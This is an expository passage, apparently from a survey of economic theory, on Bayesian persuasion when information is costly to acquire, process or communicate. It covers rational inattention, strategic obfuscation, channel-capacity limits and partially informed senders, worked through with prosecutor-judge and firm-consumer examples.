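Entropy costs also make the solution easy to compute. The beliefs at which the receiver acts without acquiring more information form one flat-sided region per action, and the sender needs to consider only the corners of these regions. There are finitely many corners, so he can check every combination. Other uniformly posterior-separable costs can produce curved regions with infinitely many candidate beliefs.

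### A judge who has to pay attention

A judge may also find it costly to read the prosecutor's report. *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Bloedel and Segal, 2021) models a receiver who incurs a mutual information cost to process the sender's signals. In *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* (Bloedel and Segal, 2019), the cost depends on how much the receiver learns about the message, including any noise in it that is unrelated to the state. The sender in effect chooses the states and the prior for the receiver's attention problem.

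A bare recommendation may then fail. In the ordinary model, the prosecutor loses nothing by replacing his evidence with the word "convict" or "acquit". But "convict" leaves the judge believing that the defendant is guilty with probability 1/2, where both verdicts are equally good. If reading the recommendation takes any effort, she acquits everyone without reading it, so the prosecutor has to make his report worth reading.

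The next table compares this judge with the one who reads for free but can investigate. We restrict the prosecutor to two outcomes, one of which proves innocence, and give each judge an entropy cost. "Belief" is the probability of guilt that the incriminating outcome conveys.

| κ | Belief, judge can investigate | Convictions | Belief, judge pays to read | Convictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 30% | 0.64 | 43% |
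| 0.2 | 0.99 | 30% | 0.75 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 34% | 1.00 | 24% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 41% | 1.00 | 7% |

A higher price κ helps the prosecutor when it stops the judge from checking his evidence, and hurts him when it stops her from reading it. As κ rises, he provides weaker evidence if the judge can pay to check it, and stronger evidence if she must pay to read it. The stronger evidence is in line with Bloedel and Segal's finding that higher attention costs tend to make disclosure more informative.

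Even a sender who shares the receiver's goals may withhold information, as when an employee gives a busy manager a summary instead of all the details. Bloedel and Segal find that with two possible actions, full disclosure is generally not the best choice. The sender should fully reveal low-stakes states and pool medium- and high-stakes states into one message. The manager then reads more carefully when the stakes are medium, because the average stakes of the pooled states are higher than that. Bloedel explains in *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, a summary for general readers, that this improves decisions by increasing the receiver's total attention.

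Full disclosure is optimal in two special cases. In the first, the receiver has a fixed capacity for mutual information instead of a cost per unit, so she will use all her capacity anyway and can choose what to ignore. In the second, there are only two states. These cases show that withholding information helps only when the receiver chooses both how much information to process and which distinctions to focus on.

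If interests conflict, the sender may use detail as a distraction. An online shop that wants to sell as much as possible can provide a lot of information about products the customer should not buy, which raises the chance that she buys one by mistake. If the sender cannot commit to a disclosure policy in advance, even a well-meaning sender can say only which action is better, because of the temptation to exaggerate.

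These results assume mutual information. Bloedel and Segal find that with other attention costs, the sender's "language" can matter, so changing the font or colour of a product description can affect behaviour without changing what the description conveys. This should not happen under Csiszár information, which does not depend on how similar two messages look.

A sender may also have reason to withhold information when the receiver studies the state rather than the message. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) give a condition under which a benevolent sender should limit what the receiver can learn in order to direct her attention. Matysková and Montes describe the model's cost as uniformly posterior-separable and the sender's disclosure as an upper limit on what the receiver can learn. In *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024), the receiver must make an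 effort to access the information, and the sender may do best by censoring favourable states.

### Choosing the price instead of the evidence

A firm may be able to control how hard it is for customers to find information, even if it can't control what information they can find. In *Strategic Obfuscation* (Linhares and Monte, 2025), a firm sets the consumer's cost of processing product information, for instance through fine print or complicated tariffs. The paper finds that the firm may encourage partial learning, which keeps sales up but causes consumer mistakes.

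For example, suppose information costs κ times mutual information and a product is good with probability 0.3. The customer gains 1 if she buys a good product and loses 0.5 if she buys a bad one, so without information she does not buy. If information is free, she buys all the good products and no bad ones, 30 percent of the total. At κ = 0.6 she buys 75 percent of the good products and 20 percent of the bad ones, and sales rise to 37 percent. If κ is high enough, she stops reading and buys nothing, so the firm wants the fine print to be hard to read, but not so hard that she ignores it.

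### Many cases and few words

In the models above, mutual information is an assumed cost. Le Treust and Tomala (2017), in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, derive this cost from a limit on communication. A firm presents many similar projects to a board of investors. Each project is equally likely to be good or bad. Funding a good one earns the investors 1 and funding a bad one loses them 7, so they approve a project only if its probability of being good is at least 7/8. The firm wants as many approvals as possible. With unlimited time, it can get 4/7 of its projects approved.

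Suppose the firm can send only one yes-or-no message for every two projects. If it uses each message to describe a single project and says nothing about the other, the board approves 2/7 of all projects. The firm does better if each message covers a pair. It always says yes if both projects are good, says yes with probability 1/6 if only one is good, and never says yes if both are bad. After a yes, each project is good with probability 7/8, so the board approves both, and the overall approval rate is 1/3.

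Linking more projects helps further, up to a limit. Le Treust and Tomala prove that the firm can never do better than the best experiment whose mutual information per project is within the channel's capacity, and that it can get arbitrarily close to this bound with enough projects. Here the bound is an approval rate of about 0.519. They also consider a noisy channel that allows one message per project but garbles a quarter of them. A firm with a single project could never convince the board through this channel, but a firm with many can approach an approval rate of 0.298.

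The capacity acts like a price per unit of mutual information, as Sims's limit on attention does. The proof relies on Shannon's coding theorems, so it justifies mutual information but not other f-divergences. It also requires many independent copies of the same problem and a sender who can encode them jointly.

When information is free, the prosecutor's best investigation conveys 0.28 bits per defendant. The theorem therefore implies that, with enough defendants, one yes-or-no message for every three and a half of them would be almost as good as unlimited communication.

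### A sender who already knows something

A drug company that applies for approval has usually seen the results of its own animal tests. The regulator can therefore learn from the company's choice of trial as well as from the trial's outcome. Jiang (2024), in *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender*, studies this situation with two states, two actions and a sender who has private but imperfect information.

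Jiang uses the pairwise Kullback–Leibler cost of Pomatto and colleagues and calls it the log-likelihood ratio cost. The sender draws evidence piece by piece, and good and bad news may have different prices, C_g and C_b. For example, bad news costs a drug company more if it must pay to keep treating patients who do not recover, while good news costs a start-up more if it pays its engineers a bonus for each working feature. The sender uses its own belief to calculate the expected cost, so two senders with different beliefs can expect different costs for the same experiment.

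The prosecutor again cannot offer conclusive proof of innocence, because this cost is infinite for any experiment that can rule out a state. For a prosecutor with no private information and C_g = C_b = C, we find that the judge's belief μ when she acquits satisfies μ(1 − μ) = C/(2 + 4C). At C = 0.25, μ is 0.092 and the judge convicts 51 percent of the time.

When the sender has private information, the prices of good and bad news determine whether the receiver gains. If good news doesn't cost too much more than bad news, a more confident sender is more willing than a less confident one to pay for an informative experiment. Each type of sender then chooses a different experiment. All but the least confident choose a more informative one than they would if the receiver knew their type, to keep less confident types from imitating them, so the receiver learns more.

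This reasoning no longer holds if good news is much more costly to produce than bad news. A confident sender expects good news more often, so it expects a higher cost and may no longer be the most willing to provide strong evidence. Senders with different information can then choose the same experiment, in which case the receiver learns nothing from their choice. In some of these equilibria, the experiment is also less informative than the one an uninformed sender would have chosen.

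Jonas Hedlund had earlier found that better-informed senders reveal more when experiments are free. Jiang shows that this can fail when experiments are costly. The ordering of types by their willingness to pay also fails under Shannon's entropy, although in a different way. For other f-divergences, it is still not known whether a regulator should welcome a sender's private knowledge.
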